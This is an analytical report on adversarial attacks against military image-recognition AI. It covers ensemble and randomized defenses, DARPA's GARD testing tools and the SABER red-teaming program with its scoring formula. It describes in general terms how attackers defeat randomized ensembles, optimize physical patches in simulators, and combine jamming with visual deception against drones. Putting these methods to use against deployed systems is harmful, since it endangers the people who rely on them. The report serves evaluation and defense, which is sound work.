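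| Attack fools each model | Independent failures | Half of attacks all-or-none | Models always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 37.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 60% |

Voting helps most when the models are already hard to fool. Above 50%, it makes matters worse. If the radar models failed independently, a vote of three would cut the basic PGD attack's success from 25% to 16%, but the improved attack's only from 47% to 46%. Real models share weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller still. (The formula counts any two errors as a failure. If two models give different wrong labels, the vote has no majority, and the system could flag the image.)

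A vote among models that fail on different images does better than a vote among models that fail independently. If each model failed on 20% of attacks but no attack fooled two of them, the vote would never fail.

### Training models to fail differently

Early methods trained models to disagree about the less likely labels (ADP) or to have different gradients (GAL), but stronger attacks later broke both. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained each model to resist attacks that exploit the others' weaknesses.

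For example, a program can train two models, A and B, using an image of a truck and an image of a tank. It alters the truck image, within a small limit, until model A computes nearly the same internal features for it as for the tank. A person still sees a truck, but A is likely to label it "tank". The program then trains B to label the altered image "truck", and likewise trains A on images that fool B. Each model learns to avoid the other's fragile clues but can keep some of its own, so the models should lose less accuracy on unaltered images than in adversarial training.

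On CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of attacks transferred between DVERGE models, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested three published DVERGE models and found that each was about 87% accurate on attacks built against the others, but attacks built against the model itself defeated it completely.

Low transfer between models doesn't rule out one attack that fools them all. Suppose three linear models each use a different third of the pixels. An attack on the first model changes only the pixels that model uses, so it doesn't transfer to the other two. But an attacker who may change every pixel by epsilon can attack all three at full strength at once. Using different models may help more against patches, because a patch has limited area and the attacker might have to divide it between the models.

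The theory behind TRS, a 2021 method, shows that low transfer requires gradients that differ between models and also change slowly as the image changes. If the gradients differ at the original image but become more alike nearby, an attack that takes several steps can still fool both models.

Adversarial training won't necessarily make models differ. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that models trained this way share weaknesses, so an attack that succeeds against one threatens them all. Researchers disagree on whether robust models also make better substitutes for an attacker to develop attacks on. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that they do, while *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds no link between a substitute's robustness and the success of its attacks. However, the second study compared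 only ten models, drawn from 68, and its correlations ranged between −0.5 and 0.5, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

### Choosing a model at random

A system can also pick one model at random for each image, which takes a third of the computation of a three-way vote. This is called a moving-target defense because the system keeps changing what the enemy has to attack. If a pattern fools only one of three equally likely models, it works a third of the time, so a tracker following video would get the right label in about two frames out of three. But random choice doesn't lower the average success of a transferred attack. A pattern with a 40% chance of fooling each model has a 40% chance of fooling whichever one the system picks.

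Randomizing the input works in a similar way. The system shifts, resizes or adds noise to each image before classifying it, so the attacker can't know exactly what the network will receive. In both cases the attacker can respond by optimizing the average over all the variants:

maximize over δ: p₁ × L₁(x + δ) + p₂ × L₂(x + δ) + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the system uses the first variant and L₁ is that variant's loss. The attacker doesn't have to predict the random choice, because a change that fools most variants will work most of the time. When there are too many variants to list, the attacker samples a few at each step. People who design printed patterns already average over distance, light and angle, so a small random shift probably adds little to their work.

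Testing a system by maximizing the average loss can also make it look more robust than it is. Suppose one model's score depends only on pixel 1, another's depends only on pixel 2, both scores are 0.9, and the attacker can make a change of Euclidean length 1. Changing pixel 1 alone lowers the first score to −0.1, so the attack works half the time. Maximizing the average loss splits the change equally between the pixels, which lowers each score by only 0.71 and fools neither model, so the defender would wrongly conclude that the defense is perfect.

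Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same problem in real networks. They tested a published defense that chooses between an adversarially trained model and another trained on attacks against the first. Their own attack takes the models in turn and looks for a change that fools one more without losing those it already fools. The table shows robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained model | Random pair, average attacked | Random pair, models attacked in turn |
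|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The apparent gain of 11 to 15 points became a loss of about 5, so the defender would have done better to use the robust model every time. Choosing randomly among the three DVERGE models did worse, scoring 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under the new one. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later strengthened the attack by taking the models in random order.

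### Replacing models in the field

If a defender uses only a few models and the attacker knows them, the attacker may find one change to the input that misleads them all. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises this objection to choosing randomly among three to six models and proposes that each device generate its own models. The device runs several of them together and can use them to detect attacks. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) regularly replaces its whole pool of models with a new pool that the defender has prepared in advance. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) periodically updates its pool to make an attacker's knowledge of the old models useless.

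These systems mainly protect against an enemy who learns about a fixed model by probing it. A transfer attack needs no probing, so changing the model's weights may do little to stop it. In the RAND experiment, retraining the same design on the same data would have gained the defender only about two points. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) compared several such defenses against both transfer attacks and probing. Its new attack strategies evaded detection up to 50% more often than earlier ones.

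### Secrecy, captured drones and testing

Armed forces can gain some protection by keeping their models and images secret, as the simulated radar attack shows, but captured equipment can expose them. If a thousand drones run one model, an enemy who recovers it from a single wreck can build a white-box attack against all of them. Encrypting the weights would make this harder, but the enemy could still show patterns to a working drone and watch how it responds. Such feedback raised the success rate of attacks on the deepfake detectors from 20% to 64%.

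Drones running the same model also make the same mistakes. If a pattern has a 40% chance of fooling that model, three drones viewing a tank from similar angles will all miss it about 40% of the time. If each ran a different model with the same 40% chance of being fooled, and the models failed independently, all three would miss it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. Using different models across a fleet requires no extra processor on any drone.

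An enemy would soon recover all the models from wrecks and could then optimize a pattern against the whole set. If three models are equally common and each wreck yields the one it carried, the enemy needs an average of 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 wrecks. With ten models, it needs about 29.

Every additional model also needs testing. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials without an error. Three models need 900, and replacing all three every month would take 10,800 trials a year. Rerunning recorded images is cheap, but test flights are expensive. If the models vote on each answer, testers can test them together as one system in 300 trials, but they need to repeat the trials whenever a model is replaced. Models generated on each drone would go into use without any outside test. Choosing a model at random also makes failures hard to reproduce unless the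 drone records which model it used.

A few fixed models are therefore easier to justify than a constantly changing pool. The deepfake results suggest that the models should differ in design, pretraining and data, because attacks transferred more often between models that shared any of these. For radar developers, data would be the hardest of the three to vary, since they have few labelled images to divide among the models.

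## DARPA's GARD program and its test tools

Many defenses looked strong until somebody attacked them with more skill or effort than their inventors had. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year program to find more general defenses and better ways to test them. Its main public legacy is a set of testing tools. DARPA does not appear to have published a final report with scores for the defenses that GARD's teams developed.

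### What DARPA asked for

In its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA described an arms race in which attackers kept finding ways around each new defense. It asked researchers to develop a theory of why machine learning models are vulnerable, build defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and test those defenses in realistic scenarios, each with its own assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and resources. DARPA refused to fund work on defenses against single, specific attacks.

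GARD's first phase was to last 12 months and cover systems with one sensor. The second would last 18 months and add systems with several sensors, such as two cameras, and attackers who could query the model. The last phase, also 18 months long, would combine different kinds of sensor, let the defender collect more data during an attack, and give attackers full knowledge of the model. Every defense team had to work on still images as well as sound, video or both.

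An organisation that built defenses could not also build the testbed, so that no team would control the test of its own work. DARPA's *GARD* credits the public tools to Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Program manager Bruce Draper put the total at about 15 partners in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. Universities developed most of the defenses, while companies did most of the testing work.

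DARPA treated GARD as basic research and excluded military systems and datasets. The published tests therefore involve cars, pedestrians and public overhead images, and none measures how well a defense protects a system that identifies tanks. The testbed included satellite radar images, but the task was to classify types of land.

DARPA also told the teams to use published attacks and not to develop their own. The testers could adapt those attacks to each scenario and add new ones as researchers published them. Even so, a defense could pass every test but fail against an enemy who invented a new attack.

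### How DARPA defined success

DARPA planned to score each defense by how much of the accuracy lost to an attack it restored. The scores use four accuracy figures:

- N: an undefended model on unaltered inputs
- P: the undefended model under attack
- M: the model under attack with the new defense
- B: the model under attack with an existing defense, such as adversarial training

The two main scores are:

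share of lost accuracy restored = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%. An existing defense raises it to 30% and a new one raises it to 50%. The new defense restores 40 of the 80 lost points, or half, and it restores twice as much as the existing defense. DARPA's goals rose steeply from phase to phase:

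| Phase | Share of lost accuracy restored | Improvement, images | Improvement, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 30% | More than 1.3 times | More than 1.3 times |
| 2 | More than 70% | More than 2 times | More than 10 times |
| 3 | More than 95% | More than 3 times | More than 100 times |

The ImageNet figures from RobustBench show how ambitious the last row was. The best network restored 78% of the accuracy that an ordinary network lost under attack (59.68 / 76.52), about twice as much as the early adversarially trained one, which restored 38%. That would just meet the phase 2 goals for images and miss the phase 3 goals. (The 78% is probably too generous, since an ordinary network of the same size as the best one would have started from a higher clean accuracy.)

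The early network restored 38% of the lost accuracy, so even a perfect defense would have restored only 2.6 times as much. A score above 3 is possible only if the existing defense restores less than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, a score above 100 requires an existing defense that restores less than 1%. DARPA apparently expected to start almost from nothing in those two areas, where researchers had published little by 2019.

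Neither score includes the accuracy that a defense causes a model to lose on unaltered inputs. DARPA planned to consider other drawbacks separately, including the computing time and energy a defense uses and the errors it introduces. Both scores also look better when testers attack the defended model less effectively than the undefended one.

### How an evaluation runs

DARPA (2021) released four resources to the public. One was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of ready-made attacks and defenses. IBM started ART before GARD, and the program's teams expanded it. Draper described ART as a tool for people who build AI systems. Armory, the testbed from Two Six Technologies, is for people who test systems, including ones they didn't build.

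Armory uses ART's attacks and runs an evaluation in four steps:

1. The tester writes a configuration file that names the model, the dataset, the attack and the defense.
2. Armory runs the model on unaltered inputs and records its score.
3. It attacks the inputs and scores the model again.
4. It adds the defense and repeats the measurement.

All attacks and defenses share one programming format, so a tester can swap one without rewriting the rest. According to *armory-testbed*, the software's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, Armory runs each test in a container, a package that holds all the programs the test needs. This helps other laboratories reproduce the results.

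A standard procedure can still produce a weak test. In Armory's results, one image classifier was 93% accurate on unaltered images and 6% accurate after an attack that adds the same faint pattern to every image. The reference defense compresses each image in the JPEG format, which removes some fine detail. To test it, the developers reused images they had altered to fool the undefended model. An attacker who allowed for the compression might have fooled the defended model more often.

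The third resource, APRICOT, is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. It lets researchers test a detector on physical patches without printing any. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Intel and MITRE, lists APRICOT's drawbacks. The patches can't change in response to a new defense, some of them don't work on every model, and some objects in the photographs have no labels.

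A simulated successor, Dynamic APRICOT, solves the first problem by putting green rectangles into computer-generated scenes. A tester can fill each rectangle with a new patch and adjust the patch's colours to the scene's lighting. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks succeeded on 99 of 100 test images, both with and without the reference defense. The weaker one succeeded on 56 without the defense and 61 with it.

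Google Research supplied the fourth resource, a set of practice defenses with known flaws. Each is based on a common idea for a defense, and researchers learn to evaluate defenses by working out how to break these examples. DARPA explained that developers often believe a defense works against many attacks, only to find that a small change defeats it.

Armory's tutorials teach a similar lesson with a defense that blanks out a random half of each image. The tutorial's attack averages its calculations over 100 random blankings, as attacks on other randomized defenses do.

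DARPA released the GARD tools openly because it hoped to follow the example of cryptography, where public attempts to break a system have made later systems stronger. Enemies can get the tools too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use their simulator to improve a patch. In their example, a patch designed on one video of a pedestrian worked poorly on other videos, while one designed on ten varied videos worked best.

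### Simulated street scenes

Liu and colleagues built their tool on the driving simulator CARLA. The tool places a green rectangle in a street scene and applies the attacker's pattern to it, and the simulator adds light, shadow and reflections. The tester can then change one condition at a time, such as the weather or the camera's movement, which would be very hard to do in a real street.

GARD's seventh evaluation used scenes of this kind. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, recreated its 20 images for detecting vehicles and pedestrians because the released data lacked details they needed. They attacked the detector supplied with Armory, with no defense in place.

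The original test pasted the finished patch into the image, but Xu and colleagues had the simulator display it as part of the scene. They started from an ordinary piece of street art and limited how much the attack could change each pixel. The score is average precision, which here counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Patch in the scene | Largest change per pixel value | Average precision |
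|---|---|---|
| Unaltered street art | None | 43.3% |
| Altered street art | 2/255 | 33.2% |
| Altered street art | 4/255 | 17.1% |
| Altered street art | 8/255 | 4.2% |
| Any pattern, standard attack | No limit | 38.7% |
| Any pattern, new attack | No limit | 0.0% |

The standard attack ignored how the simulator would change the pattern's appearance, and it did little damage even with no limit on the size of its changes. The new attack checked how the detector responded to the fully simulated scene at each step. With changes of only 8/255, it added 95 false detections across the 20 images and made the detector miss 130 more objects. The detector was already poor, missing about 300 objects without an attack.

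A similar experiment with real paper suggests that faint patterns can survive printing. Xu and colleagues printed six photographs and took pictures of the printouts with a phone. The network recognised five of the unaltered photographs. With changes of 4/255, it recognised three after the standard attack and none after the new one. The experiment was small, and the attackers could practise with the model, printer and camera. They also cropped the phone pictures to the printed images, so distance played little part.

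DARPA partly funded this new attack under GARD, although it had told teams to rely on published ones. The rules let DARPA negotiate changes if the published attacks weren't good enough.

### Tracking a person past a patch

Armory also supplies 20 simulated videos for testing whether a tracker can follow a person who walks past a patch in the background. The patch is meant to pull the tracker away from the person. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 100%.

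Das, Peng and Chau (2022) tested a defense on these videos in *SkeleVision*. They trained a tracker to follow people and also locate their joints, hoping it would learn what a human body looks like and focus less on the patch. They tested it against an attacker who knew everything about the tracker, trying several weights for the joint-locating task and increasing the number of steps the attack could take.

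| Attack steps | Ordinary tracker | Small weight on joints | Large weight on joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 48.3% | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 28.2% | 30.6% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 18.4% |

With the small weight, the tracker gained 3.6 points against 10-step attacks but only half a point against 1,000-step attacks. With the large weight, it did better than the ordinary tracker up to 100 steps and worse at 1,000. Das and colleagues conclude that the extra training makes the tracker harder to attack, but this holds only when the attacker has little computing time. An enemy who prepares a patch weeks in advance has time to run the extra steps, and the defense does almost nothing against him.

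Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* gives scores for a different tracker. On the test videos, an attack cut its score from 52% to 15%. The reference defense raised the score under attack to 17% but lowered the score without an attack to 45%.

### Defenses that failed when conditions changed

Liu and colleagues used their simulator to test patch defenses outside the conditions their designers had in mind. One defense relied on the camera staying still. It blanked out everything that didn't change from frame to frame, which removed the patch on the wall and left the moving pedestrian. When the researchers moved the camera slightly, the whole background changed between frames and the defense no longer removed the patch. It would be a poor choice for a drone, whose camera is almost never still.

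Another defense searched for patches by their unusual colours and fine detail. Its developers had trained it on low-resolution images, and it correctly located the patch in one of them. In a high-resolution image, one part of the defense put the patch in the wrong place, and another found it but also marked many harmless areas. Ordinary objects probably looked more like patches because sharper images contain more fine detail.

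Liu and colleagues present these results as example images and don't report how often either defense failed. The results still matter for military use because a vehicle's resolution in an image changes whenever an aircraft climbs or its camera zooms. A force would have to test a patch defense at every height and zoom setting it plans to use.

### The published scores against the goals

Armory's documentation gives results with and without a reference defense for several scenarios. The table applies DARPA's first score to these results, using each scenario's own measure instead of accuracy. The new entries come from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. Each pair lists the result without the defense first.

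| Scenario | Clean score | Score under attack | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following one person | 0.52, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.17 | 5% |
| Street scenes, colour and depth images | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.50, 0.57 | 18% |
| Overhead images, patch 100 pixels wide | 0.284, 0.232 | 0.076, 0.092 | 8% |
| Following several people | 0.55, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.34 | None |

No reference defense reached the 30% that DARPA wanted in the first phase. The JPEG compression defense in the last scenario did more harm than the attack. The overhead images are the closest to a military task, and on them the defense lowered clean mAP by 5 points and recovered less than 2 points under attack. It recovered nothing against a weaker attack on the same images.

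A single score can hide the kind of damage an attack does, as the street scenes show. Under attack, the detector found 75% of the real objects, down from 94%, but it reported about 23 false objects per image instead of one. The defense cut that only to about 14. A commander would have trouble picking out the real targets from such a list.

The reference defenses were the standard that GARD's teams were supposed to beat, so these figures show how low that standard was, not how well GARD succeeded. A team could have improved on a reference defense several times over and still have recovered less than half of the loss.

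The published scores also come almost entirely from digital or simulated attacks on small test sets, often of 20 videos or images. DARPA had planned at least one physical test in each phase, but the results are hard to find.

### The end of the program

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the AI office could adapt them to military needs.

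Turek also said that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical patches and noise patterns. That may be true, but it means only that no better defenses existed, and the ImageNet results show that a state-of-the-art defense can still be far from reliable. Without the teams' scores, nobody outside the program can tell whether any team met the phase 3 goals.

Draper was more cautious in his interview. He did not expect anyone to find "one defense that will be perfect forever", and compared the problem to ordinary computer security, where new attacks keep appearing. He hoped developers would build their systems around ART so they could quickly add new defenses as researchers released them. This approach depends on someone finding a defense for each new attack and on users installing it in time.

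The testing tools have outlasted the program. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, Two Six Technologies archived the original Armory in 2024 and replaced it with a simpler library, funded by DARPA and an Army contract for JATIC, a Pentagon project on AI testing tools. Public use seems modest, with 61 downloads of the new library in one recorded month and 227 of the old one. Those figures would not include copies shared on military networks.

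GARD's tools were meant for AI in general. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a related program would deal more specifically with the military (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). DARPA's later SABER program tests military AI directly.

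## Friendly red teams in exercises and test programs

GARD mostly tested models on altered or simulated images, whereas a military red team attacks a complete system in the conditions where soldiers would use it. Its members are friendly personnel who play the enemy so that the force can learn of a weakness before a real enemy exploits it. The US military has well-established procedures for red-teaming its computer networks, but not the AI in its vehicles and drones. DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program aims to develop procedures for red-teaming that AI.

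### How a field test differs from a benchmark

Researchers who run a benchmark keep nearly everything constant so that they can compare models. In a field test, most of those things vary.

| | Benchmark such as RobustBench | Red team in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One model | Sensors, data links, software and operator |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights and design | Whatever the team can find out |
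| Input | A fixed set of image files | A live view that changes with light, weather and movement |
| Attack | Small changes to pixel values | Printed patterns, projected light, jamming, hacking |
| Result | Share of images classified correctly | Speed of a vehicle, or share of missions completed |

Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army officer who manages SABER, presented the program to possible contractors in March 2025. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points where an enemy could attack a typical system. The enemy can change the scene, interfere with a sensor, corrupt the data between the sensor and the model, break into the computers that hold the model, or probe the model to learn how it works. Some of the eight points concern the training data. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of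 AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that ends with the AI making a mistake. For example, a red team might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the model's weights, use them to design a patch that fools the model, and print the patch on matte material. The attack fails if any step fails. DARPA counts only attacks that act on the AI, so a team that hacked the steering directly would get no credit.

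Suppose a patch fools a vehicle's camera model in 90% of laboratory trials. In the field, the red team has a 60% chance of learning enough about the model to design such a patch. The vehicle has a 70% chance of passing the patch at a suitable angle and distance, and there is an 80% chance that no other sensor corrects the mistake. If these chances are independent, the patch works in the field about 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8).

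A determined team would put out more than one patch. If it knows enough about the model, each patch works 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 50.4% of the time, and at least one of five works 97% of the time. The 0.9 is the only one of these figures a benchmark would show. All five patches fail if the team has misjudged the model, so the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.97 = 58%.

When testing computer networks, Pentagon testers first identify the security requirements and possible points of attack, then look for weaknesses together with the system's developers, and later attack the system as an enemy would. According to Bastian's slides, AI testing has not moved past the early stages, where testers think about requirements and look for weaknesses in isolation. He added that the Pentagon had no test range suited to this work and no rules for certifying AI red teams.

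He also told the contractors that operational AI red teaming "does not exist". The call for proposals makes the weaker claim that no well-developed capability exists. The RAND team that filmed a patched Jeep from a drone had already done part of this work, but it knew the models it was attacking and did not have to hack or jam anything.

### Two exercises, on the ground and in the air

DARPA planned SABER as a single 24-month program. The first four months are for preparation, the next nine for an exercise with a ground vehicle, the nine after that for an exercise with a drone, and the last two for writing up the lessons. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and can try new ones in the later experiments.

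| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Optical, perhaps thermal |
| Movement | Predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Place that bidders should plan for | Seattle | West Point, New York |

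The ground vehicle should be harder to deceive because the red team has to deal with more sensors. DARPA confirmed this in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), when a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough. The drone has fewer sensors, but the team can't predict where it will come from, so a pattern that works from only one direction may never face its camera.

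The bidder named DARPA's RACER program in its question as the source of the ground vehicle, and DARPA did not correct this. If the bidder was right, the choice of speed as the measure matters because RACER's caution in unusual conditions would let the red team slow the vehicle without making it mistake one object for another. Bastian's slides list the vehicle's estimate of its own uncertainty among the functions an attack could affect indirectly.

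According to the call for proposals, no one will give the red team passwords, hidden access or the model's weights before the attack. But in its answers to bidders, DARPA said it would try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which is presumably even less access than black-box. Both can be true if the team can obtain the weights during some experiments. Comparing the levels would show how much secrecy protects a whole system. In RAND's test on small photographs, secrecy made a difference of only ten percentage points.

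Contractors develop the attack tools, a government team uses them, and other research teams bring the vehicles and drones. The government team also plans the exercises and assesses the damage, so it will judge the success of its own attacks and has some reason to choose conditions that favor them. GARD separated roles more strictly, since a team that built defenses could not also build the testbed.

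SABER also gives the red team nine months to improve its attacks on each system but doesn't pay anyone to improve the defenses. DARPA told bidders that the red team would share its findings with the developers, but that there would be no back-and-forth between the two sides during the experiments. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) presents the project as defense, but it contributes to defense only indirectly, through those shared findings. A strong result for the red team would therefore show how vulnerable the system was, but not how hard it would be to repair.

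### Whether laboratory attacks set an upper limit

SABER is based on the premise that laboratory attacks, in which the attacker usually has the model's weights and controls the whole image, give an upper bound on what an enemy could achieve in battle. DARPA calls it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice, and writes in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that laboratory findings therefore "don't necessarily reflect" how attacks would work in real operations.

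RAND's patches and Woo and Lee's strips around a car both did less damage in the field than in digital tests, which supports the premise.

The premise holds only if the laboratory and field attacks are of the same kind. Woo and Lee's strips were more effective than their roof patch in digital tests but less effective in the street, so a force relying on laboratory rankings could misjudge which attack is the greater threat. In Reifschneider's simulations, severe glare and spray helped the attacker. A laboratory study of patches also can't establish the maximum effect of the same patches combined with jamming.

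The drone exercise shows why the combination of jamming and deception matters. Developers give drones AI partly so that they can finish a mission after the enemy has jammed the link to the operator. Bastian's slides show a red team first using electronic warfare to cut off human control, then feeding false data to the AI that takes over. By then the operator, who might have spotted the pattern, can no longer see the video. Even if the patch never fools the camera model more often in the field than in the laboratory, it could do more damage to the mission than its laboratory success rate suggests.

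An upper bound is still useful to a commander if it is low. If a white-box attack with complete control of the image fools a model 5% of the time, a printed version of the same attack is unlikely to do better. For most models in this field, however, the laboratory figure is closer to 100%, so only field tests can show how large the risk is.

### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures the red team with a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

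ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 12, P is 0.6. T is the time the team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA scales T and C to between 0 and 1 after the baseline experiment. The three weights, written θ, add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A low P, T or C raises the score.

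For example, weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, with P = 0.6, T = 0.4 and C = 0.2, give a sum in brackets of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45 and an ARTE of 2.22. DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth. With 2.22 as the baseline, the 40% target is 3.11, which requires the sum to fall to 0.32.

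The team could reach that in very different ways, as these invented cases with the same weights show:

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| More damage, same time and cost | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| Same damage, far less time and cost | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| Stops the vehicle, at the greatest time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Has no effect, takes no time and costs nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

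So the red team can meet the final target without slowing the vehicle any further, and doing nothing scores as well as stopping the vehicle by the most expensive means. DARPA can reduce the problem by changing the weights. With 0.8 on performance and 0.1 each on time and cost, the attack that stops the vehicle scores 5 and doing nothing scores 1.25. But the 40% target is hard to interpret unless DARPA also publishes the weights and the three separate values.

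DARPA included time and cost because it wants to see a range of workable attacks, not a single best one. An enemy would often prefer a patch that a soldier can put up in an hour to a slightly better one that takes a month. (How far a defender can exploit the attacker's costs is a separate question.)

Bastian's slides describe 1/ARTE as a stand-in for operational security risk, which is confusing because 1/ARTE falls as the attack becomes more effective. The slides also use the mission failure rate to measure the drone's performance under attack. If the evaluators put that rate into the formula in place of the success rate, P would rise as more missions failed, and the red team would lose points for successful attacks. The definition in the call for proposals avoids this problem because its P compares the same measure with and without an attack.

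The formula has no term for how easily the other side would notice the attack. An operator who sees a large pattern beside the road can drive around it and report it so that other units do the same. DARPA says it will experiment with stealth in each exercise, but the results won't appear in ARTE. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a reconnaissance drone that returns without photographs counts the same as a strike drone that hits the wrong building.

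A single score also does not show how much of the result is due to luck. Suppose a drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 11 of 20 with one. P is 11/16 = 0.69, but the 25-point fall in the success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 28 points, so the attack may have done almost nothing. A week-long experiment may be too short for many more flights, particularly if the team also wants to vary the weather, the route and the level of access. Testers could rerun the recorded sensor data in software to get more trials, although the drone in the recording would not react to what it saw.

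Scores from the two exercises aren't comparable, because DARPA sets the weights for each and scales time and cost from each exercise's baseline. A score of 3 on the ground and 4 in the air therefore doesn't mean that drones are more vulnerable.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first contracts date from February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems. HigherGov's contract database entry *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a Lockheed Martin contract worth up to $4,699,075 that runs until the end of January 2028, and reports that DARPA received 51 bids. In May the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part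 in field tests with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous vehicles.

The three contracts total about $12.6 million over two years, split among several companies, though there may be other contracts. That is a small sum for a program that has to combine printing, hacking and jamming, and DARPA had warned bidders that the budget would be limited. DARPA also planned to hire one company to combine all the attack tools in a kit, and hopes other red teams will use it after the program ends.

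If the 24 months began on 1 February 2026, the vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. By October 2026 the team would have had time for the baseline and one experiment with new tools. No results appear to be public, and any results may remain unpublished because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

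The intended users are the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army office that supplies imitation enemy systems for tests. Bastian's longer-term aim is software that takes a description of a system and recommends which attacks to try. It would help a small team cover many systems, but it could recommend only the kinds of attack its developers had included.

SABER covers only AI that interprets sensor data, not systems that generate text or images. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry had focused its red teaming on generative models and was neglecting the older kind of machine learning used in battlefield systems.

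### The dispute over testing capacity

SABER expects its methods to be used by the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, but that office has lost much of its staff. Congress created the office to check independently whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. By law it approves the test plans of the largest programs and reports the results.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the Pentagon's operational test office. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Defense News (2025) reported that the office would shrink from 94 staff to 46 and that the department expected to save $300 million a year. The order also ended the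 office's contractor support.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had left the Pentagon's testing office with less capacity to oversee tests. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO found that Hegseth had cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, and that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The figure of 126 is higher than the one Defense News gave, probably because some authorized posts were vacant.

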